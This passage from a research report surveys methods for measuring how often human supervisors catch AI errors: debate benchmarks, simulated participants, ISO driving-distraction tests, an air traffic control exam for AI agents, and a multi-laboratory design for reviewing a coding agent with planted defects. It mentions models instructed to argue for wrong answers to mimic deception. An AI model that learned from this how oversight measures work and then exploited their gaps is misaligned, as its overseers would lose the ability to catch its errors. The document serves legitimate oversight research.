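Readers can therefore rescore an experiment that used human judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who questioned a single human adviser had a catch rate of 60% and a false intervention rate of about 12%, for a score of 0.96. Debates between people, with 84% of judgments correct, scored 1.36. When GPT-4 argued instead, a single adviser scored 1.22 and debate scored 1.12. Rescoring does not change this study's conclusions, although Sudhir and colleagues are right that accuracy was a poor basis for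 comparing debate with other methods.

They demonstrated the benchmark on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides without help | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Judge questions a single adviser | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Judge follows a debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but only by a small margin, because the model was already good at judging these problems. It judged far worse when it questioned an adviser than when it worked alone. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study could not read the story and would have scored about zero without help, but they did much better when they questioned an adviser. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a laboratory that had tested only the model might have advised people against questioning an adviser,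 even though it helps them.

The benchmark also depends on AI systems that researchers instruct to argue for wrong answers. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that its results hold only if this behavior resembles real deception.

### Do simulated participants behave like people?

The broadest test, *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt 12 well-known experiments on judgment, strategic games and social behavior and ran them with language models as participants. It tested ten models, each with four kinds of instructions: none about identity, a request to act as a human participant, a demographic profile, and a profile with a life story. Each simulated experiment used the same number of participants and the same statistical analysis as the original.

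The first score measures whether people and models support the same conclusion:

agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

Here h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and m is the same probability given the models' data. The effects in the 12 experiments are strong and have been confirmed repeatedly, so h is close to 1 and agreement is close to m. A perfect simulation would score nearly 1. The average score was 0.40, and the best combination of model and instructions scored 0.53. Most effects appeared either clearly or hardly at all in the models' data.

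The second score compares the sizes of the effects. The researchers estimated that a perfect repetition with people would score 0.93, allowing for chance, while the best simulation scored 0.27. The models' effects were often roughly the right size on average, but the large ones were not reliably the ones that are large in people, and the correlation between the two sets of effects never exceeded 0.31. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers need the effects to be ranked correctly when they use simulated participants to decide which of several ideas to pursue.

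Demographic profiles improved agreement for nine of the ten models, but adding life stories did not consistently improve it further. Larger models were not better at imitating people, and mixing several models made the results worse. The models usually recognized the experiments, so they had learned the published findings, but they still failed to reproduce them.

Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and much more capable ones now exist. None of the 12 experiments involved supervising an AI system. The results show that researchers can't assume models will behave like people, but they don't show how much a simulated supervisor's catch rate would differ from a human supervisor's.

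A more capable model may even be a worse stand-in for a human supervisor. In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right far more often than people even before the debate. A judge who already knows most of the answers faces a different task from one who has to work out which debater to believe. Researchers can tell a capable model to act like a beginner, but its simulated mistakes may not match the ones real beginners make.

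Other tests compare simulated participants' self-reports with those of people. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) recreated the Minecraft rescue missions with teams of language models and gave them a survey on trust, coordination and leadership like the one the human teams had filled in. Even a perfect match between the simulated and human answers wouldn't show that the simulated teams notice the same errors as human teams, because people's own ratings of trust only weakly predict what they do.

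### What stand-ins are good for

Simulated participants are useful for testing a study before recruiting anyone. A language model can work through every screen and reveal a broken log, an ambiguous instruction or a task that nobody can complete. Some people may misunderstand the same instructions the model does, but people may also misunderstand ones it follows correctly, so the study still needs a small pilot with real participants.

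A synthetic reviewer can also help a laboratory plan a study. The laboratory can assume a catch rate for each of two screens, simulate 1,000 studies and count how often its analysis detects the difference. The catch rates are explicit assumptions, which the laboratory can vary.

Recorded or scripted people work well for comparing AI systems because every system faces the same human behavior. They can show, for example, that one robot keeps its distance from a moving arm better than another.

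Simulated participants cannot establish how often real reviewers catch errors. If a simulated reviewer catches 60% of errors in 10,000 trials, the margin of error is about one percentage point, but that margin covers only chance variation within the simulation. If real reviewers catch 40%, running more simulated trials would not reveal the difference.

The evidence doesn't yet support using simulated reviewers to choose between two safeguards either, but researchers could test this use cheaply. They could run simulated reviewers through the requests and four approval screens from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, using models whose training data predates the experiment. If the simulated reviewers reproduced the fuller screen's effects on both the catch rate and the false intervention rate, researchers would have some reason to trust their results for a fifth screen on the same task. Researchers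 would need new human data before relying on simulated reviewers for a different task.

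## Standard tests on people in driving and air traffic control

Car makers need to know how much a navigation screen or voice assistant distracts drivers, so they test people. Laboratories run these tests with different simulators and drivers. To make the results comparable, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published detailed standards for the tests and a procedure for checking one laboratory's set-up against others. In both tests described here, participants do a secondary task, such as using the device under study, at the same time as a standard task. Their score on the standard task worsens as the device takes up more of their attention.

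### A signal and a button

In the Detection Response Task, participants receive a signal every 3 to 5 seconds and press a button attached to one finger as quickly as they can. ISO (2016) standardized three versions of the test as ISO 17488. The signal is a small light on a headset near the eye, a light at a fixed place in front of the participant, or a vibrating motor on the shoulder. The vibration suits devices with a screen because participants don't have to look for it.

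The test measures response time, the average delay between signal and button press, and hit rate, the share of signals the participant answers in time. Researchers discard presses within 100 milliseconds of a signal, which are too fast to be real responses, and count a signal as missed if the participant hasn't responded after 2.5 seconds. A two-minute run contains about 30 signals, so each miss lowers the hit rate by about 3 percentage points. Many participants miss hardly any signals, so response time is the more useful measure.

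ISO cautions that slow responses don't directly imply a higher risk of crashing. A driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds might still respond promptly to every signal, because watching takes little mental effort, but looking away from the road for that long is dangerous. Results can also be misleading when a device needs a button press every second or so, because the participant then has to use their hands for both tasks. ISO leaves the experimental design and statistics to the researchers, so two laboratories can follow the standard and still run different experiments.

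### Eighteen lane changes

The Lane Change Test, which ISO (2010) standardized as ISO 26022, is a simple driving simulation. Participants steer along a straight three-lane road at a fixed 60 km/h. Signs about 150 meters apart stay blank until the car is 40 meters away, then show which lane to take. A run has 18 lane changes and lasts about three minutes. ISO specifies details such as the size of the signs and the maximum delay (120 milliseconds) between turning the wheel and seeing the view change. At least 16 licensed drivers must take part, and each drives both with and without a secondary task.

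The software compares the path each participant drives with a reference path:

mean deviation = area between the two paths / distance driven

In the basic version, the reference path is the same for everyone and allows 0.6 seconds to react to each sign. In the adaptive version, which ISO requires for comparing devices, the software fits the path to how each participant drives without a secondary task.

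Suppose a distracted driver starts every lane change one second late but otherwise follows the basic path perfectly. The car travels 16.7 meters in that second. Lanes are 3.85 meters wide and a third of the changes cross two lanes, so the average change moves the car 5.13 meters sideways. Each late change therefore adds 16.7 × 5.13, or about 86 square meters, of deviation over 150 meters of road, which raises the mean deviation by 0.57 meters. Missing one single-lane change and staying in the wrong lane until the next sign adds 0.21 meters. A driver who misses three such changes scores about as badly as one who is always a second late.

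Participants can also protect their driving score by neglecting the device. For example, they may stop using it at every sign and take much longer to finish the secondary task. ISO therefore requires researchers to record performance on that task too.

### Calibrating a laboratory

A laboratory's readings may still be unusual because of a fault in its equipment or an experimenter who explains the task badly. ISO (2019) provides a check for this in the technical specification ISO/TS 14198. The laboratory runs its normal test but replaces the device with a calibration task, a reference task that lets it compare its readings with those of other laboratories or with its own earlier ones. ISO describes three:

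| Calibration task | What participants do | Test it calibrates |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Tracking Task | Use arrow keys to keep a drifting bar on a center line | Lane Change Test |
| Surrogate Reference Task | Find one larger circle among 50 others and mark its position | Lane Change Test |
| n-back | Hear a digit every 2.25 seconds and repeat it (0-back) or the one before it (1-back) | Detection Response Task, combined with driving |

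With the tracking task, the procedure has six steps:

1. The laboratory places the second screen 28° to the side of the participant's straight-ahead view and 20° away from it vertically, with a tolerance of 2° each way.
2. It recruits at least 16 licensed drivers. For the Lane Change Test, ISO recommends following an earlier study's sample, typically balanced by gender with an average age of 32 to 45.
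3. The experimenters give every participant the same instructions, which ISO has written out in full.
4. Participants practice the tracking task alone, until they can keep the bar from reaching the edge for a minute at twice the difficulty of the real test. They also practice driving, and then both tasks together.
5. They do both tasks at once for at least two minutes.
6. The laboratory compares its results with reference data from several laboratories.

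The parameter λ defines the difficulty of the tracking task exactly. The further the bar is from the line, the faster it moves away, so an uncorrected error grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time in seconds. The error doubles every 1.4 seconds at the test setting of λ = 0.5 and every 0.7 seconds at the practice setting of λ = 1.

ISO provides the reference data in two annexes, one for each driving test. A set-up counts as calibrated if its values lie within a one-sided 99% confidence interval of these data, or a two-sided 98% interval. ISO accepts some borderline results but strongly recommends that the laboratory then check its data and equipment. Passing shows that the set-up is suitable for measuring distraction, not that any device is safe to use while driving.

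The minimum of 16 participants for the Lane Change Test draws on experience from *Lane Change Test* (Bengler, Mattes and colleagues, 2010), a calibration study across several laboratories. A sample this small can reveal only large faults. Suppose drivers' mean deviations have a standard deviation of 0.4 meters. The averages of groups of 16 then have a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, so an interval that passes 98% of sound laboratories must extend 0.23 meters on either side of the true average. A laboratory whose equipment adds 0.1 meters to every reading would still pass about 91% of the time.

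The practice rules matter because participants get better at combining the Lane Change Test with a realistic secondary task, as Petzoldt, Brueggemann and Krems (2014) confirmed. Some of this learning carried over to similar secondary tasks, so a laboratory that reuses experienced participants may make a device look less distracting than it is.

### The same ranking with different readings

Laboratories agree more readily on which of two tasks is more distracting than on the exact measurements. Lansdown's *Lane change test* presents British data from a multi-laboratory calibration exercise and reports broadly similar trends at every laboratory. However, sites that followed a draft of the standard got very different mean deviations, even when participants had no secondary task.

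In *Study of Reproducibility of Pedal Tracking and Detection Response Task*, Iwasa and Hashimoto (2015) used a cheaper set-up, combining the detection test with a tracking task on game pedals. They ran almost the same procedure in three places in the United States, with different experimenters and participants. They tested four types of secondary task (two visual and manual, two based on listening and speaking), each with an easy and a hard version. The differences between task types and between difficulty levels were similar in all three places. Iwasa and Hashimoto conclude that the method gives reproducible comparisons between tasks. This is a narrower claim than saying that a given response time means the same thing everywhere.

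Young, Hsieh and Seaman, in *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, compared responses in a laboratory and on a real road. Changing the memory task from 0-back to 1-back slowed responses by 90 milliseconds among 16 people in the laboratory and by 135 milliseconds among 15 others on the road. With standard errors of 21 and 34 milliseconds, the difference could easily be due to chance. Making the circles harder to find did not slow responses in either place, which suggests that the test is sensitive to mental effort rather than visual difficulty. Among the 17 participants in a preliminary report, the harder circles had made responses significantly faster, but this effect disappeared in the full sample of 31.

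Petzoldt and Krems (2014), in *How does a lower predictability of lane changes affect performance*, changed the Lane Change Test. In the standard version, drivers can see the blank signs in advance and know roughly when the next instruction will come. They made the signs appear less predictably and, in a third version, added signs that required no lane change. Mean deviation from the basic path rose, but the pattern across secondary tasks stayed much the same. Mean deviation from the adaptive path did not differ significantly between versions.

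One exception was that secondary tasks worsened driving more, compared with driving alone, in the least predictable version than in the standard one. A task that seems harmless in the standard test might therefore show an effect in a less predictable one. The three versions were tested in successive experiments with only 69 participants in total, so smaller changes in the pattern could have gone unnoticed.

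The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, tested whether laboratories could leave out the driving. Its report, *Detection Response Task (DRT) Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement Application* (Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014), compared a driving simulator with an identical parked car in which participants did not drive. All 48 participants used both. Responses were faster without driving, but the tasks ranked in the same order. Tuning a radio slowed people most, followed by the 1-back task and then the 0-back task. Hit rates without driving were so close to perfect that they no longer distinguished the tasks.

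A larger follow-up found that the setting can matter more. Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues (2019), in *Detection Response Task Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement for Auditory-Vocal Tasks*, assigned 192 people to four groups, each of which used one version of the signal in one setting. The results suggested that some tasks are more demanding in the simulator, where people do them intermittently, than in the parked car, where they do them continuously. The researchers concluded that the simulator was the better place to test.

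Researchers can correct for some of these differences by running an easy and a hard reference task alongside the device. The device's position between them is:

position = (device − easy task) / (hard task − easy task)

Suppose responses in laboratory A take 400 milliseconds with the easy task, 500 with a voice assistant and 600 with the hard task. In laboratory B, the figures are 500, 650 and 800. The assistant would meet a fixed limit of 600 milliseconds in laboratory A and fail it in laboratory B, but in both it falls 50% of the way from the easy task to the hard one. Comparing these positions corrects for one laboratory's readings all being higher or more spread out than the other's, but not for a setting that makes only some tasks harder, which the 2019 results suggest can happen.

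### Limits in the US distraction guidelines

A regulator that sets a fixed limit needs laboratories to agree on absolute values. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for screens and controls in cars limit drivers' glances away from the road to 2 seconds each and 12 seconds in total per task. An earlier industry guideline allows 20 seconds in total, so the same device can meet one guideline and fail the other.

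The NHTSA guidelines recommend a sample of 24 participants, with three men and three women in each of four age groups: 18 to 24, 25 to 39, 40 to 54, and 55 and over. This prevents a laboratory from testing only young people, who might find a new device easier to use. But six people per group are too few to support firm conclusions about any one age group.

Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* that NHTSA had not published guidelines for voice systems by January 2026. They point out that even brief glances away from the road can add up to more than the 12-second total when a conversation lasts for minutes.

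Monk and colleagues tested Google's voice assistant Gemini Live with 32 drivers on public roads. The easy reference task was following route guidance on a screen, and the hard one was a memory task. Talking to the assistant took about as much mental effort as a hands-free phone call, and both fell between the two reference tasks. Glances away from the road lasted well under 2 seconds on average.

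The researchers, two of whom work for Google, conclude that the results support using such assistants while driving. The detection test alone could not have shown that the assistant was safe, so their conclusion relies on separate studies of everyday driving, which have not found more crashes during hands-free calls. Conversation does slow reactions in experiments, but drivers may compensate by driving more slowly or leaving more distance.

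### Measuring the effort of working with AI

Researchers have also used the detection test outside cars. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from a chatbot, while a motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds. Responses to the vibration were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, although the students did not rate the work as more demanding. Responses were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when the chatbot was no longer available.

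The experiment also illustrates ISO's warning about busy hands. Participants typed only when they had the chatbot, and typing made it harder to press the button. White and colleagues removed the periods of typing, which made up 2.6% of the observations. Including them would have made the estimated slowdown 13.5%.

The study did not measure a catch rate. Quiz scores were high with and without the chatbot, so they couldn't show much about understanding either. Slower responses could mean that the chatbot distracted participants or that they were carefully checking its explanations. If they were checking, a supervisor who does worse on the detection test may be catching more errors.

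### A controllers' exam for AI agents

Air traffic control trainees, by contrast, must show that they can do the whole job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts a trainee course to test AI agents. NATS, a UK air traffic control company, teaches the five-month course under rules from the national regulator. Trainees practice on about 30 simulator exercises and then take exam exercises they have not seen.

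The AI agents follow the same pattern. Their developers can use the practice exercises freely, but not the three half-hour exam exercises. An instructor watches each exam run, writes a report and grades the agent on a four-point scale for safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighboring airspace. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and judges each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Carvell and colleagues left out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes.

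The two prototypes tested were Falcon, which searches for efficient routes, and Hawk, which follows rules based on interviews with experts. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk in no category. In August, after revisions, Hawk was satisfactory in every category except safety. It had kept all aircraft the required distance apart, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. To ensure separation, controllers must give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. A score based only on violations of the required distance would have missed this weakness.

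The developers revised Hawk after reading the assessor's comments on the first exam. If the second exam used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

Carvell and colleagues tested how consistently instructors grade by having at least seven of them independently assess each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by AI agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second measure, Kendall's W, was 0.64, which corresponds to almost the same average correlation. Instructors agreed about as well on the trainees' runs as on the agents' runs.

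Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but a grade from one instructor is still fairly uncertain. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability rises when judges' scores are averaged, gives about 0.91 for seven instructors, compared with 0.59 for one. The written reports and the assessor's review may reduce this uncertainty, but the study did not measure how often two assessors would agree on the final judgment.

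The researchers also checked their simulator against the one at the college by replaying trainees' recorded instructions and comparing the aircraft's paths. In the exam exercise with the least accurate replay of the three, 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths, which is half the minimum horizontal and vertical separation. The researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand to make sure that the differences had not created or removed a conflict between aircraft.

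Other developers can use the assessment. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another agent, which its developers plan to test with the same assessment. NATS does not publish the exercises, but Carvell and colleagues intend to release an open equivalent.

### From attention and competence to caught errors

Researchers studying AI supervision could adopt much of this procedure, including word-for-word instructions, practice to a set standard and comparison with other laboratories' results, but they would need different measures. The detection test's signal is unmistakable and comes about 15 times a minute, whereas an AI system's error may be rare and look like correct work. A supervisor could respond to every vibration within half a second and still approve a wrong payment. Take-over time is closer to supervision, but it measures how quickly a driver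 steps in, not whether a reviewer recognizes a mistake. A calibration task for AI supervision would therefore have to include errors to catch.

The air traffic exam tests whether an agent can do the job, as the human version does for a trainee. Neither tests whether a controller would notice an agent's mistakes, but the simulator could be used for that. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), qualified controllers can watch an agent direct the simulated traffic, question it, intervene and replay the run. A laboratory could ask controllers to supervise Hawk and use the instructors' reports as a list of its errors. The reports from the August exam would give seven errors in 90 minutes. Because each correction would change the traffic that follows, researchers would have to restart the simulation from the same point before each error, so that every controller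 had the same seven to catch.

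## How to make results comparable across laboratories

Laboratories can make their results comparable by agreeing beforehand on parts of their studies, or by varying those parts systematically in one large experiment. None of the supervision studies described so far did either.

### Five criteria and an open repository

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled human-AI experiments and found that results varied widely and that most researchers had built their own software and test materials. Some papers lacked the numbers needed for pooling, so the team calculated them from raw data, measured them off published graphs or asked the researchers for them. They left out experiments when none of these methods worked.

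They therefore urge the field to develop five kinds of shared guidelines, which they call commensurability criteria. The last column gives examples of how the guidelines might apply to people who review a coding agent's work.

| Criterion | What laboratories would agree on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task designs | A set of benchmark tasks for people working with AI | The same collection of functions to review |
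| Quality constraints | Acceptable performance for the person, the AI system and the two together | Reviewers must pass a short Python test |
| Incentive schemes | How participants earn payments and bonuses | The same deduction for every missed defect |
| Process types | A classification of screens, workflows and forms of interaction | "Person approves each function before release" |
| Evaluation metrics | Well-defined measures for the person, the AI system and the two together | Catch rate and false intervention rate |

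Vaccaro and colleagues also propose an open repository for raw data, code, the AI systems' outputs, logs of participants' actions, and documentation. If it held enough studies, researchers could use them to train models that predict which design would work best in a given setting.

The five criteria are general, and the field would still have to specify the tasks and thresholds. None explicitly covers the base rate, which strongly affects catch rates, and only the quality constraints touch on participants' skill. Two laboratories could therefore follow all five and still get very different catch rates. The repository could help sooner, because researchers can deposit their data before the field agrees on these tasks and thresholds.

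### Varying many settings in one planned space

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, propose a larger change. They argue that behavioral researchers usually vary one or two factors, fix everything else more or less arbitrarily, and often don't record those choices. When two such studies disagree, nobody can tell which of their many differences is responsible. The alternative is an integrative experiment, which has three steps:

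1. The researchers list every setting that might matter, drawing on earlier studies and practical experience. Each setting is one dimension of a "design space", and every possible experiment is a point in that space.
2. They run experiments at many points across the space.
3. They fit a model that predicts the result at any point, and test it on new experiments.

The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of settings. A supervision study might vary the base rate, time limit, penalty for a miss, feedback, type of error, approval screen, other work and participants' skill. With only two values each, these eight settings give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Twenty settings give more than a million, so researchers have to sample. They can choose combinations at random, spread them evenly, or use the model to select the experiments that would improve it most.

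In cognitive psychology, Baribault and colleagues (2018) tested a published claim that a cue can influence people who don't consciously see it. They randomly varied 16 details, such as the cue's color, across nearly 5,000 very small experiments. The cue had an effect only in conditions where people could see it. Vandekerckhove recalls in *Commensurability engineering is first and foremost a theoretical exercise* that he and his colleagues first planned an ordinary replication, but changed their plan because they would have had to decide too many details that researchers rarely report.

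### A working case: punishment in public goods games

The first full demonstration, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), studied when punishment helps a group. More than 2,500 papers had already examined punishment in such games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026).

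In a public goods game, each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiply the fund and divide it equally among the players. With four players and a multiplier of 2, each coin in the fund returns half a coin to every player, so the contributor loses half a coin but the group gains one. In some versions, players can pay to fine each other. Fines discourage people from keeping their coins, but they cost both sides money, so the group may end up poorer.

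The preprint *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes an experiment that varied 14 settings, including the size of the group (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), whether players could chat, and whether they could punish. Games came in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was possible. The first wave spread 160 pairs evenly across the possible combinations of settings and ran each pair once. The second ran 20 new, randomly chosen pairs 8 to 12 times each. In total, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions.

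In the second wave, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of the coins available. Average earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes everything, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings, with a fall from 0.72 to 0.40 in one and a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

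The published summary gives a range from a 44% reduction to a 43% improvement. The 43% comes from the less precise first wave, where the researchers had to group similar settings to estimate effects. The largest improvement in the second wave was 29%, and even this is probably somewhat too high, because chance usually inflates the largest of 20 uncertain estimates.

Alsobay and colleagues then used a model fitted to the first wave to predict earnings with punishment in the second. The model explained 53% of the variation between settings. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2% and that of 500 laypeople 5%, and none of the 553 individually did better than the model. The comparison is still uncertain because there were only 20 settings to predict, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics' average forecast just includes zero.

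Chat was the most useful setting for prediction. Scrambling the information about it raised the model's error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important setting, whether players' coins started in the shared fund or in their own accounts. The settings also interacted. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat, so researchers who varied only length could have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether their software had a chat window. Supervision studies may have similar interactions. In the road-hazard experiment described earlier, participants missed rare targets more often only when they received feedback.

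The study provides little evidence about differences between laboratories or kinds of people, because one team ran all the games with participants from two online platforms. In the MIT Sloan announcement, Almaatouq also warns of a large gap between these simplified games and real situations. He advises policymakers to run an integrative experiment in the setting they care about.

### Objections to the design space

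The proposal for integrative experiments appeared with 31 commentaries, several critical. Some critics argue that nobody can choose the dimensions of a design space objectively, because researchers include the settings they already suspect matter. Their theories then shape the results from the start. These critics say that researchers running a conventional study make only tentative assumptions about what they leave out.

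Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the first version of the space doesn't have to be right. If two experiments at the same point give different results, a dimension is missing. If experiments at distant points give the same result, the dimensions that separate them may be irrelevant, and researchers can drop them.

This reply works only if the missing setting varies between experiments. In the punishment study, all participants used the same software and came from the same two platforms. If the results depended on something about that software, thousands more games on it would not have revealed this. Laboratories with different equipment and participants are more likely to expose a missing setting.

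Another objection is that laboratories can agree on every setting and still disagree about what they are measuring. A more detailed list of settings would not settle whether a programmer has caught a defect if they recognize it but fail to repair it, or whether an assistant makes an error by calling the airport without being asked.

Vandekerckhove supports experiments that vary many settings, but he argues that researchers need a theory before they can judge whether two experiments are comparable. Without germ theory, for example, it would seem irrelevant whether doctors washed their hands between patients. With a good theory to connect the experiments, he adds, it matters little whether anyone planned the design space in advance.

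For yes-or-no approvals, signal detection theory can help make results comparable across laboratories. If two laboratories with different base rates report conflicting catch rates, readers can compare d′ instead, provided that both also report false intervention rates. The theory is less useful when a supervisor rewrites an agent's plan or takes over halfway through a task, because such work doesn't divide neatly into yes-or-no decisions.

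### One common test or many

Even a well-defined common test could mislead, because safety depends on how people use a system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle may have to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone overseeing hiring software may need training in ethical reasoning. We can therefore learn little about one kind of oversight by testing the other.

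Averaging several tasks into one score can hide which approval screen is better for a particular task. Suppose people using screen A catch 80% of wrong payments and 30% of privacy leaks, while people using screen B catch 50% and 60%. Both screens average 55%, even though a company whose agent only pays invoices should choose A and one whose agent only handles medical records should choose B.

A reasonable compromise is for every laboratory to run the same short set of review tasks, followed by tasks from the field it studies, such as payments or medical records. The shared tasks would show whether one laboratory's participants were unusually skilled or its instructions unusually clear, and the field-specific tasks would measure performance in the intended use.

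Researchers could also use the core to correct for differences between laboratories, but only if laboratories with high catch rates on the core also have high catch rates on the domain task. Suppose laboratories' true catch rates on a domain task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If these rates correlate at 0.8 with precisely measured core results, adjusting for the core reduces the standard deviation to 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation falls only to 9.5 points, and the adjustment is hardly worth making.

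Nobody has measured this correlation for supervision tasks. The programming study gives some reason for caution, since its catch rates varied widely across six short assignments in the same language. A core would need many different errors so that results don't depend on a few unusually easy or hard ones.

A fixed core of tasks would also become less useful over time, because developers might design approval screens around its errors and participants might share the answers. Laboratories could replace some of the tasks each year and compare the old and new versions on the tasks that remain.

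The core is therefore better suited to checking laboratories than to ranking products. Researchers should publish its results beside those of the domain tasks and not combine the two into one safety score.

### Why laboratories matter as well as people

Studies with many participants can still give the wrong answer if all of those participants come from one laboratory. Vandekerckhove gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average across several experiments. Applied to laboratories, it becomes:

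variance = σ² / P + τ² / k

P is the total number of people, and k is the number of laboratories. σ² is the variance between people within a laboratory, and τ² is the variance between laboratories' true results. The standard error is the square root of the total.

Suppose the true average catch rate is 40% and each person faces one scored error. The variance between people is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose also that laboratories' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the variance between laboratories, τ², is 0.1² = 0.01.

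With 400 people in one laboratory, the variance is 0.24/400 + 0.01/1 = 0.0106, and the standard error is 10.3 points. With 400 people split across eight laboratories, 50 in each, the variance is 0.24/400 + 0.01/8 = 0.00185, and the standard error falls to 4.3 points.

| Laboratories | People in each | Total people | Standard error | Range for 95% of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 10.3 points | 20% to 60% |
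| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10.0 points | 20% to 60% |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 7.5 points | 25% to 55% |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 5.6 points | 29% to 51% |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 4.3 points | 32% to 48% |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 6.5 points | 27% to 53% |

Testing ten times as many people in one laboratory hardly improves the estimate, but testing 80 people in eight laboratories gives a better estimate than testing 4,000 in one.

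A single laboratory also can't detect this problem from its own data. With 400 participants, it would calculate a standard error of √(0.24/400), or 2.4 points, and report a margin of error of about 5 points. The true margin is about 20 points, because the calculation leaves out the differences between laboratories.

The 10-point spread is an assumption, but a plausible one. In the programming study, swapping the numbers of beginners and intermediate programmers would have lowered the catch rate by 11 points. Laboratories that recruit from different universities or companies could easily differ this much.

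Comparing two approval screens is easier than estimating a catch rate. If every laboratory tests both screens, a difference that affects both equally, such as more skilled participants, cancels out. The only differences between laboratories that still matter are those in the benefit of the new screen. Suppose that benefit has a standard deviation of 5 points between laboratories, and the catch rates are 40% and 60%. With a total of 200 people per screen, the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points if one laboratory tests them all and 5.2 points if they are divided equally among eight. Additional laboratories therefore still help, but less than they do when estimating a catch rate.

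Almaatouq and colleagues suggest dividing an integrative experiment among laboratories by assigning them different points in the design space. If each laboratory ran only its own points, however, nobody could tell the effect of a setting from the effect of the laboratory that tested it. Each laboratory should therefore run several points, and all laboratories should have some points in common.

### A design for supervising a coding agent

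The following design applies these ideas to measuring how many of a coding agent's silent defects programmers catch before approving its code. Eight laboratories each recruit 50 people who write code at work and give them the same Python test, so that readers can compare participants' skill across laboratories.

The laboratories share an archive of 200 functions written by coding agents, 120 of them correct and 80 defective. Half of the defects are the agents' own mistakes and half are planted. Independent programmers check every function and record where each defect is. Participants can read and run the code but can't question the agent. This keeps the study repeatable, but its results apply only to reviewing finished work.

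Each participant approves or rejects 20 functions, with up to four minutes for each. In every laboratory, a random half of the participants see 2 defective functions (a base rate of 10%) and the other half see 10 (50%). All participants are told their base rate, so they don't work from different guesses about it. Two of the defects, one natural and one planted, appear at the same positions in both groups. The main comparison uses only these two, so both groups have had the same amount of practice when they reach them.

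Each participant is scored on two defects, which differ from person to person. Across 400 participants, each of the 80 defects is scored ten times. If catch rates for individual defects have a standard deviation of 20 points, using 80 defects instead of 6 reduces the standard error from the choice of defects from 8.2 points to 2.2.

**A stated cost rule.** Participants begin with a bonus. They lose 30 cents for each defect they approve and 10 cents for each correct function they reject, and the researchers use the same weights in their analysis. A supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 who followed this rule perfectly would get these results:

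| Base rate | Catch rate | False intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 7% |
| 50% | 93% | 49% |

Participants are adjusting too little to the base rate if their catch rates differ much less than this between the two groups. Readers who consider a missed defect 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, as in the pharmacy example, can recalculate the weighted total of errors. But a later study would have to test how participants behave when they are scored that way.

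Every laboratory has both base-rate groups. If the base rate has the same effect in every laboratory, and the two scored decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the difference between the groups' catch rates has a standard error of at most 3.9 percentage points.

All participants finish with a calibration task, in which they review the same ten reference functions, five of them defective. This task comes last because seeing so many defects earlier could make people more suspicious during the main task. As with the ISO procedure for driving tests, each laboratory compares its average with the others'. With 50 people and five defects each, the check can reliably flag only laboratories that differ by well over 10 points. A flagged laboratory looks for faults in its software or instructions before anyone sees its main results. If it finds none, its data stay in the analysis, because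 removing unusual laboratories would hide the spread between laboratories that the study is meant to measure.

The laboratories publish their raw data, with one row for every decision. Each row contains codes for the laboratory, participant and function, along with the base rate, the position in the session, the decision, the time taken, the tests the participant ran and the participant's Python score. With 30 decisions from each of 400 people, the file has 12,000 rows, which is small enough to open in a spreadsheet.

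The researchers also publish their analysis plan before they begin. Once they know how much laboratories differ, they could turn the study into an integrative experiment by adding settings, such as shorter time limits or a different approval screen.

### What European law requires

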